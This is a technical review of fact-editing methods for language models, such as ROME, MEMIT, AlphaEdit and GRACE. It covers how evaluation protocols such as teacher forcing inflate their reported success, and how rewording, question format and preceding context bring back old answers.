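# How well edited facts hold up in language models: rewording, long context and conflicting prompts

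## What is a fact edit, and how is its success normally measured?

Fact editing, also called knowledge editing or model editing, means changing a single fact in a trained language model without retraining it. A language model continues text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) from the words so far. In an example from *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025), an unedited model typically continues "Tim Cook, who works for" with "Apple", while a successfully edited model continues it with "Amazon". Like any edit, this one keeps the subject (Tim Cook) and the relation ("works for") and replaces the old answer (Apple) with a new one (Amazon). If the edited model later gives "Apple" again, that is a reversion.

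People edit facts in models because models go out of date. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019, which might still rank Theresa May above Boris Johnson as UK prime minister. Retraining fixes this, but it is slow and expensive. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) puts the training of Meta's LLaMA model at 21 days on 2,048 processors and more than $2.4 million. An edit can take seconds, but it is only useful if the model also gives the new answer to prompts other than the one used to make the edit.

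### Kinds of editor

The simplest editor is fine-tuning, which is ordinary training continued on the new sentence. Each step shifts the model's parameters, or weights, to make "Amazon" more likely. With one sentence to learn from, the model tends to overfit. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the model preferred the new answer on every edited prompt, but it kept the right answer on only 40% of prompts about similar subjects, down from 78%. Capping the size of the weight change raised that figure to 70% but lowered success on paraphrases from 88% to 49%.

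A learned editor is a second network trained to make the edits. The best known is MEND, from the 2021 paper by Mitchell and colleagues, which converts the weight change that fine-tuning would have made into a more targeted one. Each training example contains an edit, a rephrasing of the edit and an unrelated input. Training penalises MEND when the edited model misses the rephrasing or changes its output on the unrelated input. In a large model, the fine-tuning change to one weight matrix has around 100 million entries, too many to feed into a network, so MEND works on the two much shorter vectors whose product is that change.

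Locate-then-edit methods work out which layers of the model produce the fact, then calculate a small change to those layers directly, without a second network. ROME changes one layer for one fact. MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), spreads the change over several layers and can install thousands of facts at once. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a step before the change is applied, which removes any component of the change that would alter the layer's output for a large sample of other facts. Fine-tuning, MEND and the locate-then-edit methods are all weight editors because they store the new fact in the model's parameters.

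External-memory methods leave the model's parameters unchanged. GRACE attaches a codebook to one layer. Each entry holds a key (the layer's input vector when the model made the error), a replacement value and a radius. When a new input lands within the radius of a stored key, GRACE substitutes the stored value. Otherwise the layer runs as before. Hartvigsen and colleagues note that a wider radius makes the edit more general but also makes it interfere with more unrelated inputs. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents SERAC, which stores edits as text. A small classifier predicts whether a question falls under a stored edit, and if so, a separate small model answers in place of the main one.

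In-context editing takes the least work of the editing methods. It puts the new fact in the prompt, ahead of the question, and changes nothing else. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) defines it as joining an editing prompt to the query so that the model's most likely answer changes from the old one to the new one. Some versions supply only the new fact. Others, such as IKE, add a few examples of how to answer in line with it, as *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) describes. The edit lasts only as long as that text stays in the prompt.

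### Locate-then-edit, step by step

Locate-then-edit has become the dominant approach among weight editors, and the way it works explains many of its failures.

These models are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block (usually called an MLP), which works on one position at a time. Researchers use the logit lens to see which answer the residual stream would give partway through the model. They pass the vector from a middle layer straight to the output step, skipping the remaining layers, and read off the word probabilities. When Park and colleagues did this for an edited model with a question about the iPhone placed before the Tim Cook prompt, "Apple" gradually came back in the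 later layers.

To locate a fact, Meng and colleagues ran each prompt through GPT-2 XL three times. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the subject's tokens, which made the prediction worse. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector from the first run to test how much of the right answer's lost probability it would recover. Over 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one middle-layer vector at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLPs accounted for most of the effect at that position. For the running example, this points to the middle-layer MLPs at the word "Cook".

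ROME treats such an MLP as a store of keys and values. The first of the MLP's two weight matrices, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the residual stream at "Cook" into a key, a vector that identifies the subject. The second matrix turns the key into a value, a vector that carries properties of the subject and goes back into the residual stream. Attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the prompt, where the model produces "Apple". The edit changes the second matrix so that the same key yields a different value.

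ROME first computes the key, which is the vector at "Cook". This vector changes with the text before it, so ROME averages it over several very short random prefixes. The paper's main text describes 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, while its appendix describes 20, half with 5 tokens and half with 10. Leaving the prefixes out lowered ROME's overall score from 89.2 to 86.1. Adding ten 50-token prefixes raised the score only from 89.2 to 89.3, but the benchmark contained no long prompts, so this comparison could hardly have shown a benefit on them.

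ROME searches for the value by substituting a trial vector for the MLP's output at "Cook", measuring how probable "Amazon" becomes across the same kind of random prefixes, and adjusting the vector by gradient descent for at most 20 steps. No weights change at this stage. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Tim Cook is a" close to what they were, so that changing Cook's employer does not also change how the model describes him in general. Constrained fine-tuning, a different editing method, had this kind of side effect in GPT-2 XL. After an edit changed Liberty Island's location to Scotland, the model described the island as a university campus.

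Last, ROME changes the second matrix so that the averaged key produces exactly the new value, while changing the values of other keys as little as possible. A closed-form formula gives the change, and the similarity between another prompt's key and the averaged key determines how much the edit affects that prompt. The procedure takes about two seconds for GPT-2 XL.

MEMIT keeps the first two steps and changes the third. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it spreads the change over layers 3 to 8, with each layer contributing a roughly equal share. ROME requires an exact match, but MEMIT minimises the total error over all the facts, which lets it edit thousands at once. AlphaEdit then adds its filter, built from about 100,000 Wikipedia facts.

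### Efficacy, generalization and locality

Nearly every paper on fact editing reports the same three scores. Efficacy measures success on the edit prompt itself, such as whether "Tim Cook, who works for" now leads to Amazon. Generalization measures success on paraphrases, such as "Tim Cook is an employee of". Locality, or specificity, is the share of other facts that stay right, so a prompt about one of Cook's colleagues should still lead to Apple. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the first two reliability and generality, and its generality score, unlike the usual generalization score, also covers questions whose answers logically depend on the edited fact.

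Two datasets supply most of the test items. Meng and colleagues built one of them, CounterFact, for the ROME paper. It has 21,919 records, and its edits are deliberately false because a model may already give some probability to a true answer, which would leave an editor little to change. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The edit prompt is "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", and one of the two paraphrases is "Gazi University is headquartered in". To test locality, the record has ten prompts about other institutions in Ankara, such as "Agricultural Bank is headquartered in". Such neighbours share the old answer and tend to have internal vectors close to the subject's, so an imprecise edit is most likely to affect them too.

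The other dataset, zsRE, consists of questions with true answers. One item asks "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" (a Swiss tank), and the edit should make the model answer 1958. The rephrased version is "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?" The locality question asks when the Wave Hill walk-off, an unrelated Australian strike, ended. Meng and colleagues consider this a weak check because an edit is much more likely to damage facts about related subjects than about randomly chosen ones.

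The datasets also differ in what counts as a success. On zsRE the new answer must be the model's top prediction. On CounterFact it only has to be more probable than the old one, so an edit passes if Amazon beats Apple even when some third company beats both. Fang and colleagues compared editors this way on Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta, after 2,000 edits to CounterFact facts made in sequence:

| Editor | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Locality (%) |
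|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 8 | 11 | 89 |
| Fine-tuning | 83 | 68 | 47 |
| MEND | 63 | 61 | 45 |
| ROME | 64 | 61 | 49 |
| MEMIT | 66 | 65 | 52 |
| AlphaEdit | 99 | 94 | 68 |

ROME's low scores come from applying many edits to the same model, which it was not designed for. With one edit at a time on GPT-2 XL, it scored 100, 96 and 75. Even AlphaEdit loses 21 points of locality, despite a proof that it leaves preserved facts unchanged. The proof covers only the facts in the sample, which may not include facts about neighbours of the edited subject.

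Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the AlphaEdit row almost exactly. But at 2,000 edits, the edited models generated incoherent text even though all three scores looked excellent. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the editing or a fault in the released code caused this. After 5,000 edits, all three scores for Llama-3-8B were between 49% and 50%. Each test compares just two answers, so a score near 50% is about what chance would give and can mean that the model no longer distinguishes them. The method also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, with efficacy of 49% and 45%.

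### What the standard tests leave out

CounterFact's paraphrases change the wording around the subject but keep the subject's name. In an example from *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an edit that moves Slovenia to Antarctica often fails when the prompt calls the country "Republic of Slovenia". Reversing the sentence is also enough to make an edit fail. Meng and colleagues note in the MEMIT paper that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. Mitchell and colleagues (2022) also include other question formats, such as true-or-false questions, among the inputs that an edit should affect.

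Park and colleagues observe another gap, which is that the usual evaluation tests the new answer in isolation. A deployed model receives the question in the middle of a conversation or document. Their benchmark, CHED, therefore puts a related sentence before the question.

Both datasets also lack prompts in which a user replies that Tim Cook surely works for Apple, or in which a news article names Apple as his employer. A chatbot connected to a search engine would routinely encounter both.

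Finally, the scores cover only the words that come directly after the prompt. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the old answer can turn up anywhere in it. For example, if a model is edited so that Tim Cook works for Amazon, it should place his employer's headquarters in Seattle, but it can score 100% on efficacy, generalization and locality and still answer Cupertino.

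## Do edits survive rewording, other question formats and free generation?

An edit that works on its own prompt can still fail when someone rewords the question, asks it in another format, such as true-or-false, or lets the model write its whole answer unaided. Most edits survive rewording, but they do much worse in other formats. In free generation, some editing methods keep most of their published success on easier items, while others drop almost to zero.

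### Rewording the question

Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with each of several editors and had the model write up to 50 tokens per prompt. With MEMIT, the edits succeeded on 91% of the edit prompts and 73% of the paraphrases. With FT-M, a variant of fine-tuning, the rates were 74% and 58%. The new wording may not explain all of this drop, because some CounterFact paraphrases also begin with an unrelated sentence. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) gives an example in which a sentence about an army training camp comes before the prompt "Leonardo Balada worked in".

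These paraphrases still ask for the fact directly. Edits also hold up less well when the question is indirect, as they do when the subject's name is changed. Yao, Chen and colleagues note in a progress report that AlphaEdit scores 91% on paraphrase tests with Llama-3-8B, but edited models often give the old answer again when the same fact comes up inside a story or a multi-step question. Chen, Luo and colleagues report a similar weakness in medicine in *Beyond Memorization*, where editing a short answer into a model often produces a superficial update that generalizes poorly.

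### Changing the format

In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared seven editors across question formats. Older benchmarks include many facts that the model already knows. Llama-2-7B, for example, scored 37% on zsRE before any edit. To avoid this problem in their own benchmark, HalluEditBench, the researchers started with 143,557 facts from the Wikidata database, dropped those with more than one right answer, and tested three models on the rest. They kept only the questions that a model got wrong, more than 12,000 for each model, and sampled about 2,000 of these for testing, so every model starts at 0% on the original questions.

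The scores fell accordingly. FT-M had reached almost 100% on zsRE with Llama-2-7B, but it managed only about 60% on HalluEditBench with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. GPT-4o then wrote further questions about each fact. Llama-3-8B, for example, had named Pierrepont Hill as the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago:

| Format | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | What is the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago? | El Cerro del Aripo |
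| Reworded | What is the name of the highest peak in Trinidad and Tobago? | El Cerro del Aripo |
| Yes | Is El Cerro del Aripo the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago? | Yes |
| No | Is Pierrepont Hill the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago? | No |
| Multiple choice | The original question with four options | C |
| Reversed | Which country has El Cerro del Aripo as its highest point? | Trinidad and Tobago |

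Unedited models got some of these right, since a model can miss an open question and still recognise the answer in a list. In-context editing was the only method that clearly improved on the unedited models across the formats, although it did poorly when a user kept objecting. The weight editors either improved slightly or did worse. GRACE had the best scores on the original questions but fell below the unedited model in every other format. Its lookup probably matched questions about the same subject and pushed the model toward "El Cerro del Aripo" when the right answer was "Yes" or "C". If the lookup had simply missed the new questions, GRACE would have scored the same as the unedited model.

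Later work on newer models found similar results. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine locate-then-edit methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 2,000 edits in batches of 100. One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They asked the model to complete the sentence and to judge whether "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false. On CounterFact facts, Qwen2.5 with MEMIT edits completed 93% of the sentences correctly but judged only 37% of the statements true. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 86% and 31%. All nine methods scored lower on true-or-false judgments than on sentence completion, on both CounterFact and zsRE.

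Random guessing would score about 50%, so scores near 35% suggest that the model's answers often still reflect the old fact. However, all of these statements should be true after the edit, so a general tendency to answer "false" would also lower the scores.

Negated prompts hint at the cause. When Liu and colleagues ended the prompt with "is not", Qwen2.5 with MEMIT edits still gave the new answer 72% of the time. They suggest that the edit links the subject's name to the word "English", with little influence from the words in between. Such a link would help the model complete a sentence with "English", but not answer a question with "true". *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between writing the new answer and choosing it from a list, for two of the three editors tested.

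### How teacher forcing inflates success

Many published scores come from teacher forcing, which means scoring each word of an answer after feeding the model the correct preceding words. Suppose an edit should make a model answer "Horacio Coppola" when asked "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and suppose it has not worked. Treating each word as one token, the scoring could go like this:

1. The test program gives the model the question. The model's most probable next word is "Walter", which is wrong.
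2. The program discards "Walter" and gives the model the question followed by "Horacio". The most probable next word is now "Coppola", which is right and fairly easy to guess after "Horacio".
3. The program stops, because the right answer has two words. The score is one out of two, or 50%.

A model writing freely would have to continue from its own "Walter", so it would probably never reach "Coppola", and nothing would make it stop after two words. In practice, the program joins the question to the right answer and reads off all the predictions in a single pass, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains.

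Gu and colleagues scored the same edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with teacher forcing, without it, and with a stronger language model as judge. The questions come from zsRE, and RLEdit and UltraEdit are two newer weight editors:

| Editor | Edit prompt: teacher forcing (%) | Edit prompt: free (%) | Edit prompt: judge (%) | Paraphrase: teacher forcing (%) | Paraphrase: free (%) | Paraphrase: judge (%) |
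|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 | 44.9 | 16.3 | 33.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 | 92.1 | 67.8 | 77.8 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 | 89.4 | 64.8 | 58.4 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 83.1 | 49.2 | 52.0 |

With teacher forcing, even the unedited model scores 46%. Teacher forcing also understates how much rewording lowers scores. AlphaEdit loses 4 points on paraphrases with teacher forcing and 10 without it. AlphaEdit scores higher with the judge than under exact matching, probably because the judge accepts right answers in different words.

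### *The Mirage of Model Editing*

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how far such scoring had inflated the field's results. They built a benchmark called QAEdit, the source of the Grete Stern question, from 19,249 items in three ordinary question-answering datasets. For each model, they used only the questions it got wrong. They tested six editors (FT-M, MEND, ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and WISE) on Llama-2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, making each edit on a fresh copy of the model. WISE stores edits in a side memory and uses a router to choose between that and the original memory. They did not test in-context editing.

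The usual protocol gives the model the bare question, applies teacher forcing, stops at the length of the right answer and counts matching tokens. The realistic protocol puts a short instruction before the question and lets the model generate text until it produces a stop signal, such as a full stop or a line break. GPT-4o-mini then marks the whole answer right or wrong. Under the realistic protocol, average success on the edit prompts fell from 96% to 44% on zsRE, from 97% to 56% on CounterFact and from 96% to 39% on QAEdit.

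Rewording mattered much less than the protocol. On QAEdit, it lowered the score from 96% to 78% under the usual protocol and from 39% to 35% under the realistic one.

To find out which change did the damage, Yang and colleagues varied the parts of the protocol separately, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 QAEdit questions. Arranged cumulatively, their results for the edit prompts are:

| Scoring | FT-M (%) | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) | GRACE (%) | WISE (%) |
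|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual protocol | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Add an instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Also drop teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Also use a judge instead of token matching | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Also let the model decide when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

The instruction was little more than "Please answer the question", but it cut GRACE's success by more than half. For every other editor, success fell most at the last step, when the model had to end its answer on its own. *The Mirage of Model Editing* describes teacher forcing in its abstract as the most severe flaw because it leaks the content and length of the right answer. By these figures, leaking the length inflates scores more than leaking the content.

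The low scores at that last step need the most careful reading, because they mix wrong answers with right answers that run on badly. One edited model answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics by repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. The judge's instructions count repeated answers as wrong, although a user would still have learned the name. Another model gave the right date for April Fools' Day but then added the false claim that 1 April ends at noon on 2 April. None of the published examples of extra text clearly reverts to an old answer. Gu and colleagues also object that a judge may be biased when it reads up to 512 tokens to check an answer of fewer than five.

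The results also depend on the choice of editors. The paper's headline average of 38.5%, for Llama-2-7B-chat on QAEdit, includes GRACE at 1% and WISE at 22%, while the other four editors average 52%. On CounterFact, whose prompts are sentences to complete, FT-M, ROME and MEMIT kept success rates of 88% to 92% in Llama-3-8B under the realistic protocol. Free generation exposes serious faults in most editors, but most locate-then-edit updates survive it on simple completions.

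Making many edits in a row did far more harm. After 1,000 QAEdit edits, made one at a time, average success under the realistic protocol was about 9%, and neither ROME nor MEMIT exceeded 0.2% on any model. Yang and colleagues also tried larger batches on Llama-3-8B with FT-M, MEND and MEMIT. MEMIT did better when it made all the edits at once, but with 1,000 edits, none of the three methods reached 30% success at any batch size.

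Later papers have adopted parts of the realistic protocol. *EtCon* (2025) lets the model finish its answer and has a judge grade it, and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes free generation a core measure. *HoReN* (2026) drops teacher forcing but still gives credit for partial matches and cuts the output to the length of the right answer, so it cannot detect errors after that point.

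### Checking for the old answer too

When an edit changes an answer from "Apple" to "Amazon", a judge or a text search can confirm that "Amazon" appears and still miss "Apple" in the next sentence. Park and colleagues use a stricter rule, partly because they had seen edited models give the new answer and then revert to the old one. Within 50 tokens, the output must contain the new answer and must not contain the old one. After 1,000 edits, MEND and the in-context method IKE scored only 0–1% under this rule.

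A model can revert in this way because it predicts each new token from all the text so far. ROME and MEMIT choose their update to make the new answer more probable right after the prompt, without accounting for the sentences that follow. The model's other facts about Tim Cook still connect him with Apple. If it writes "Amazon" and then mentions the iPhone, its own text may lead it back to "Apple", as the iPhone question did in Park and colleagues' example.

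The length of the output matters for any such check. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) searches one generated text for both answers, but that text is only as long as the longer answer, so the model has no room to revert later. Pohl and colleagues, however, compared text matching with human ratings of 200 examples and found that false matches became more common when outputs ran beyond about 30 tokens. In one case, the prompt was "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" and the expected answer was Rome. The model wrote about the Italian parliament and passed only because it later said he was born in Rome.

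A test that bans the old answer can also fail good edits. After the Darrieux edit, a model could correctly give her mother tongue as English and then call her a French actress, and the test would count the word "French" against it.

The scoring method can change which editor ranks first. On CounterFact with GPT-J, Pohl and colleagues found that MEMIT ranked first of four editors when the test compared the probabilities of the old and new answers, scoring 87% against 79% for in-context editing. When the model had to write the new answer, in-context editing led by 51% to 46%.

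### Sampling many answers

Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Huang and colleagues did the same by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0. Chatbots usually draw each token at random according to its probability. If an edited model has a 10% chance of giving the old answer, a greedy test will never show that answer, but a user who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of seeing it at least once.

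Few tests draw many answers to the same question and count how often the old one appears. The closest evidence is from Gu and colleagues, who measured how much more probable the new answer was than the unedited model's answer, on a logarithmic scale. On paraphrases, the average margin was 10.9 for AlphaEdit, which makes the new answer tens of thousands of times as probable, but only 0.99 for UltraEdit, or about 2.7 times. With a margin that small, random sampling would often produce the old answer. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) report in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* that editing leaves models underconfident, which may also make other answers more likely, but they do not count how often the old one returns.

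## Does text placed before the question bring back the old answer?

A single sentence before the question can bring back the old answer. When Park and colleagues tested MEMIT edits on Llama-3-8B, 90.9% succeeded with the edit prompt alone. Success fell to 72.7% when the prompt followed a sentence with a word related to the old answer, and to 46.4% when the sentence contained the old answer itself.

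These results come from CHED, a benchmark for prefix context, meaning text placed before the question. Related words could also distract BERT, a much earlier language model from 2018. *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming* (2020) reports that putting a related word before a sentence sometimes made BERT less likely to fill a gap in the sentence with the expected word.

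### Building the distracting sentences

CHED starts from the edits in CounterFact. For each edit, Park and colleagues collected the Wikidata entities directly linked to the subject, the old answer and the new answer. For the old answer "basketball", one of these is FIBA, the sport's international federation.

Some words linked to the old answer reveal little about any particular fact. "English" appeared 10,664 times across the dataset, while "Magic Johnson" appeared once. Park and colleagues suspected that rare words would distract a model more and tested this with MEMIT. After sentences built around the rarest linked words, 72.7% of edits succeeded, the same as in the main results, compared with 88.0% after sentences built around the most common ones.

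The benchmark takes the ten rarest linked words for each entity and keeps the five closest to it in meaning, judged by the similarity of their BERT vectors. The selection rule made little difference. In a trial with 5,000 edits, success was 69.1% with these words and 71.7% with linked words chosen at random.

GPT-4o mini then wrote a sentence of up to 20 words around each chosen word. The sentence had to lead naturally into the edit prompt without naming the subject or either answer. A second set of sentences does name one of them, which brings the total to about 641,000 sentences for 21,782 edits. One edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer:

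| What the sentence contains | Word | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | Michael Jordan | Michael Jordan is often regarded as the greatest player in sports history. |
| The old answer | basketball | He started playing basketball in high school, impressing everyone with his talent. |
| The new answer | soccer | Many athletes transition from soccer to other sports when they retire. |
| A word linked to the subject | Magic Johnson | Magic Johnson's impact on the game revolutionized how point guards play today. |
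| A word linked to the old answer | FIBA | FIBA regulates international competitions, ensuring fair play among teams worldwide. |
| A word linked to the new answer | football | The football league has been a cornerstone of local entertainment for decades. |

None of these sentences contradicts the edit. Even the one about high school basketball is compatible with a later career in soccer.

### How much one sentence matters

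The main test uses the strict rule from the previous section, which counts any mention of the old answer within 50 tokens as a failure. The table shows success rates for Llama-3-8B after 1,000 edits. PMET, JEEP and EMMET are locate-then-edit methods that build on MEMIT. The last column shows the average score on five tests of general ability, including commonsense questions, trivia and programming.

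| Editor | No sentence (%) | Word linked to subject (%) | Word linked to old answer (%) | Old answer itself (%) | New answer itself (%) | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 40.1 | 49.9 |
| MEMIT | 90.9 | 82.2 | 72.7 | 46.4 | 93.6 | 47.1 |
| PMET | 79.1 | 65.7 | 57.6 | 36.0 | 85.2 | 48.5 |
| JEEP | 73.5 | 65.2 | 56.0 | 35.9 | 82.3 | 45.9 |
| FT-M | 73.7 | 67.1 | 63.7 | 67.0 | 69.6 | 16.6 |
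| EMMET | 94.2 | 92.5 | 90.5 | 78.0 | 95.3 | 7.4 |

Other models gave similar results. When the question followed a sentence containing a word linked to the old answer, MEMIT's success rate fell from 86.5% to 71.0% on Mistral-7B and from 92.8% to 69.3% on GPT-J. CoRE, an editor that Park and colleagues designed to withstand context, lost 9 percentage points on Llama-3, compared with 18 for MEMIT.

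A sentence containing the new answer usually helped, but the edit was only partly responsible for the result. The unedited model gave the new answer 40.1% of the time after such a sentence, presumably by repeating a word from it. Some edits also depend on the text before the question. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that when an edit teaches a model a whole passage, the model often fails to recall a fact from it unless the earlier part of the passage comes before the question.

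On Llama-3, EMMET was the editing method least affected by words linked to the old answer, but it also badly damaged the model. Accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 74.5% to 0.9%, and locality was 15%, against 48% for the unedited model. This damage may explain much of EMMET's resistance, since the edited model may keep giving the new answer partly because it no longer responds normally to anything else in the prompt. GPT-J is a fairer test because EMMET barely harmed it, lowering its trivia score only from 32.7% to 29.7%. There, a word linked to the old answer cut EMMET's success by 16 points, from 95.3% to 79.2%. MEMIT lost more, but PMET and JEEP each lost about 14 points, so EMMET no longer stood out.

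On Llama-3, adding context also made FT-M's edits only slightly less effective, but the edits again did serious harm to the model. Its text became highly repetitive, and its trivia score dropped from 63.9% to 6.6%.

The 46.4% for MEMIT probably exaggerates how often the model gives the old answer instead of the new one, because the strict rule also counts harmless mentions as failures, such as a remark that Jordan played basketball before soccer. A later experiment in *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) supports this reading. On CHED, AlphaEdit succeeded 88.6% of the time after sentences containing the old answer and 87.9% after sentences with a word linked to it. For MEMIT, the figures were 73.6% and 70.4%. Naming the old answer therefore did no more harm than using a linked word. The paper doesn't specify the scoring rule for this comparison, but both rules it defines for CounterFact are based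 only on the answer directly after the prompt.

Output length also matters when a word linked to the old answer comes before the question. In a separate test, Park and colleagues checked only the first 10 tokens, and MEMIT succeeded in 86.5% of cases, compared with 72.7% when they checked 50. A longer output can turn a success into a failure only if the old answer appears in the added text. If the two tests were otherwise the same, the old answer appeared between the 11th and 50th tokens in at least 14% of cases. Some of these would be real reversions and others harmless mentions.

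### Is the related word to blame?

Placing only a linked word, such as "FIBA", before the edit prompt lowers MEMIT's success rate about as much as placing the full sentence there. MEMIT succeeded 73.2% of the time with the word alone and 72.7% with the sentence. The gap between rare and common linked words also suggests that the choice of word matters.

Park and colleagues ran two further controls, again scoring only the first 10 tokens. In one, they replaced the linked word with a random word. In the other, they replaced the whole sentence with a random one. They ran both in plain text and with the sentence presented as a user's message:

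| Text before the edit prompt | Plain text (%) | User's message (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence with a word linked to the old answer | 86.5 | 73.9 |
| Same sentence with a random word instead | 88.2 | 85.2 |
| Random sentence | 92.4 | 87.4 |

Random sentences did less harm in both settings, but swapping in a random word clearly helped only in the user's message. In plain text, it raised success by less than 2 points. Park and colleagues also measured the average probability of the new answer in plain text, which was almost the same with the original sentences (70.6%) as with those containing a random word (70.0%).

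One possible reason is that the rest of the sentence stayed the same. Even without "FIBA", the example describes international competitions and fair play among teams, which could suggest basketball. The random word may also have disrupted the model in some other way by making the sentence strange.

CHED has no control that measures how often an unedited model keeps a right answer after the same distracting sentences. Irrelevant text can weaken unedited facts too. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that putting a sentence about computers before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the model's score for "Berlin". *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents cut an unedited model's score on factual questions by 30–40%, although training with such documents reduced the loss to 10%.

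Some of the drop on CHED may therefore reflect a general weakness of language models. Gu and colleagues compared edited and unedited models and found that evidence for the old answer moved the edited ones further toward it. However, the unedited model probably had less room to move because it already favoured that answer more often.

### When the distraction comes from a user

In the user's message condition, Park and colleagues used Llama-3's chat format, with the distracting sentence as the user's message and the edit prompt as the start of the model's reply. In one example, the user says they like the design of their new iPhone case, and the reply begins "Tim Cook is employed by".

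After a word linked to the old answer, MEMIT's success fell from 86.5% in plain text to 73.9% in the chat format. PMET's fell from 66.0% to 54.2%, but EMMET's only from 93.1% to 91.1%. Part of MEMIT's loss seems to come from the chat format itself, because its success after a random sentence also fell, from 92.4% to 87.4%. The distracting sentences would then account for about 8 of the 13 points lost.

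Park and colleagues suggest that models are more influenced by what users say because developers train them to follow users' preferences. Their experiment cannot confirm this, since it changes both the speaker and the format. A cleaner test would keep the chat format in both conditions and put the same sentence either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier text.

Both formats at least put the sentence before the edit prompt, which helps the comparison because position alone can have a large effect. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) reports an experiment with misleading notes meant to steer an unedited model away from correct answers. The note's position in the prompt mattered more than whether it was in the system message (the developer's instructions) or the user's message.

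### What attention can reveal about the cause

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, and each head assigns weights that set how much information it takes from each earlier token. Park and colleagues averaged these weights across all heads and layers at the final step of producing the answer. They then counted how often the linked word received more attention than any other word in the distracting sentence.

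In the unedited Llama-3, words linked to the old answer came first in 62% of cases in plain text and 69% when the sentence was the user's message. After MEMIT edits, the figures were 59% and 70%. Park and colleagues compare the 62% with a chance level of 21%, because the linked word makes up about 3 of the 14 tokens in an average sentence. Their random control, which scored 41%, is probably a better baseline.

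These figures fit the idea that attention to the linked word brings back the old answer, but the amount of attention a word gets does not determine which answer it favours. Words linked to the new answer received even more attention, ranking first in 67% of cases before editing and 69% after MEMIT edits. Yet MEMIT succeeded 88.0% of the time after those words, compared with 72.7% after words linked to the old answer.

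Comparing editors also does not show whether attention to words linked to the old answer makes edits fail. On Llama-3, editors that left less attention on those words had higher success when the words came before the question, with EMMET highest and JEEP lowest. But the editors ranked in the same order without any preceding text, so stronger edits could explain the whole pattern. The pattern did not hold on GPT-J, where JEEP left the least attention on those words but ranked fourth of five in success.

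Researchers have long doubted that attention weights show what influences a model. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights in text classifiers and concluded that the weights are only a noisy predictor of importance. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tested newer models by hiding parts of the prompt and measuring how much less likely the original response became. Averaging attention over all heads, as Park and colleagues did, predicted these effects poorly for some models, including Phi-3.5-mini. Predictions improved when Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned how much to count each head, because some heads predict the effects much better than others.

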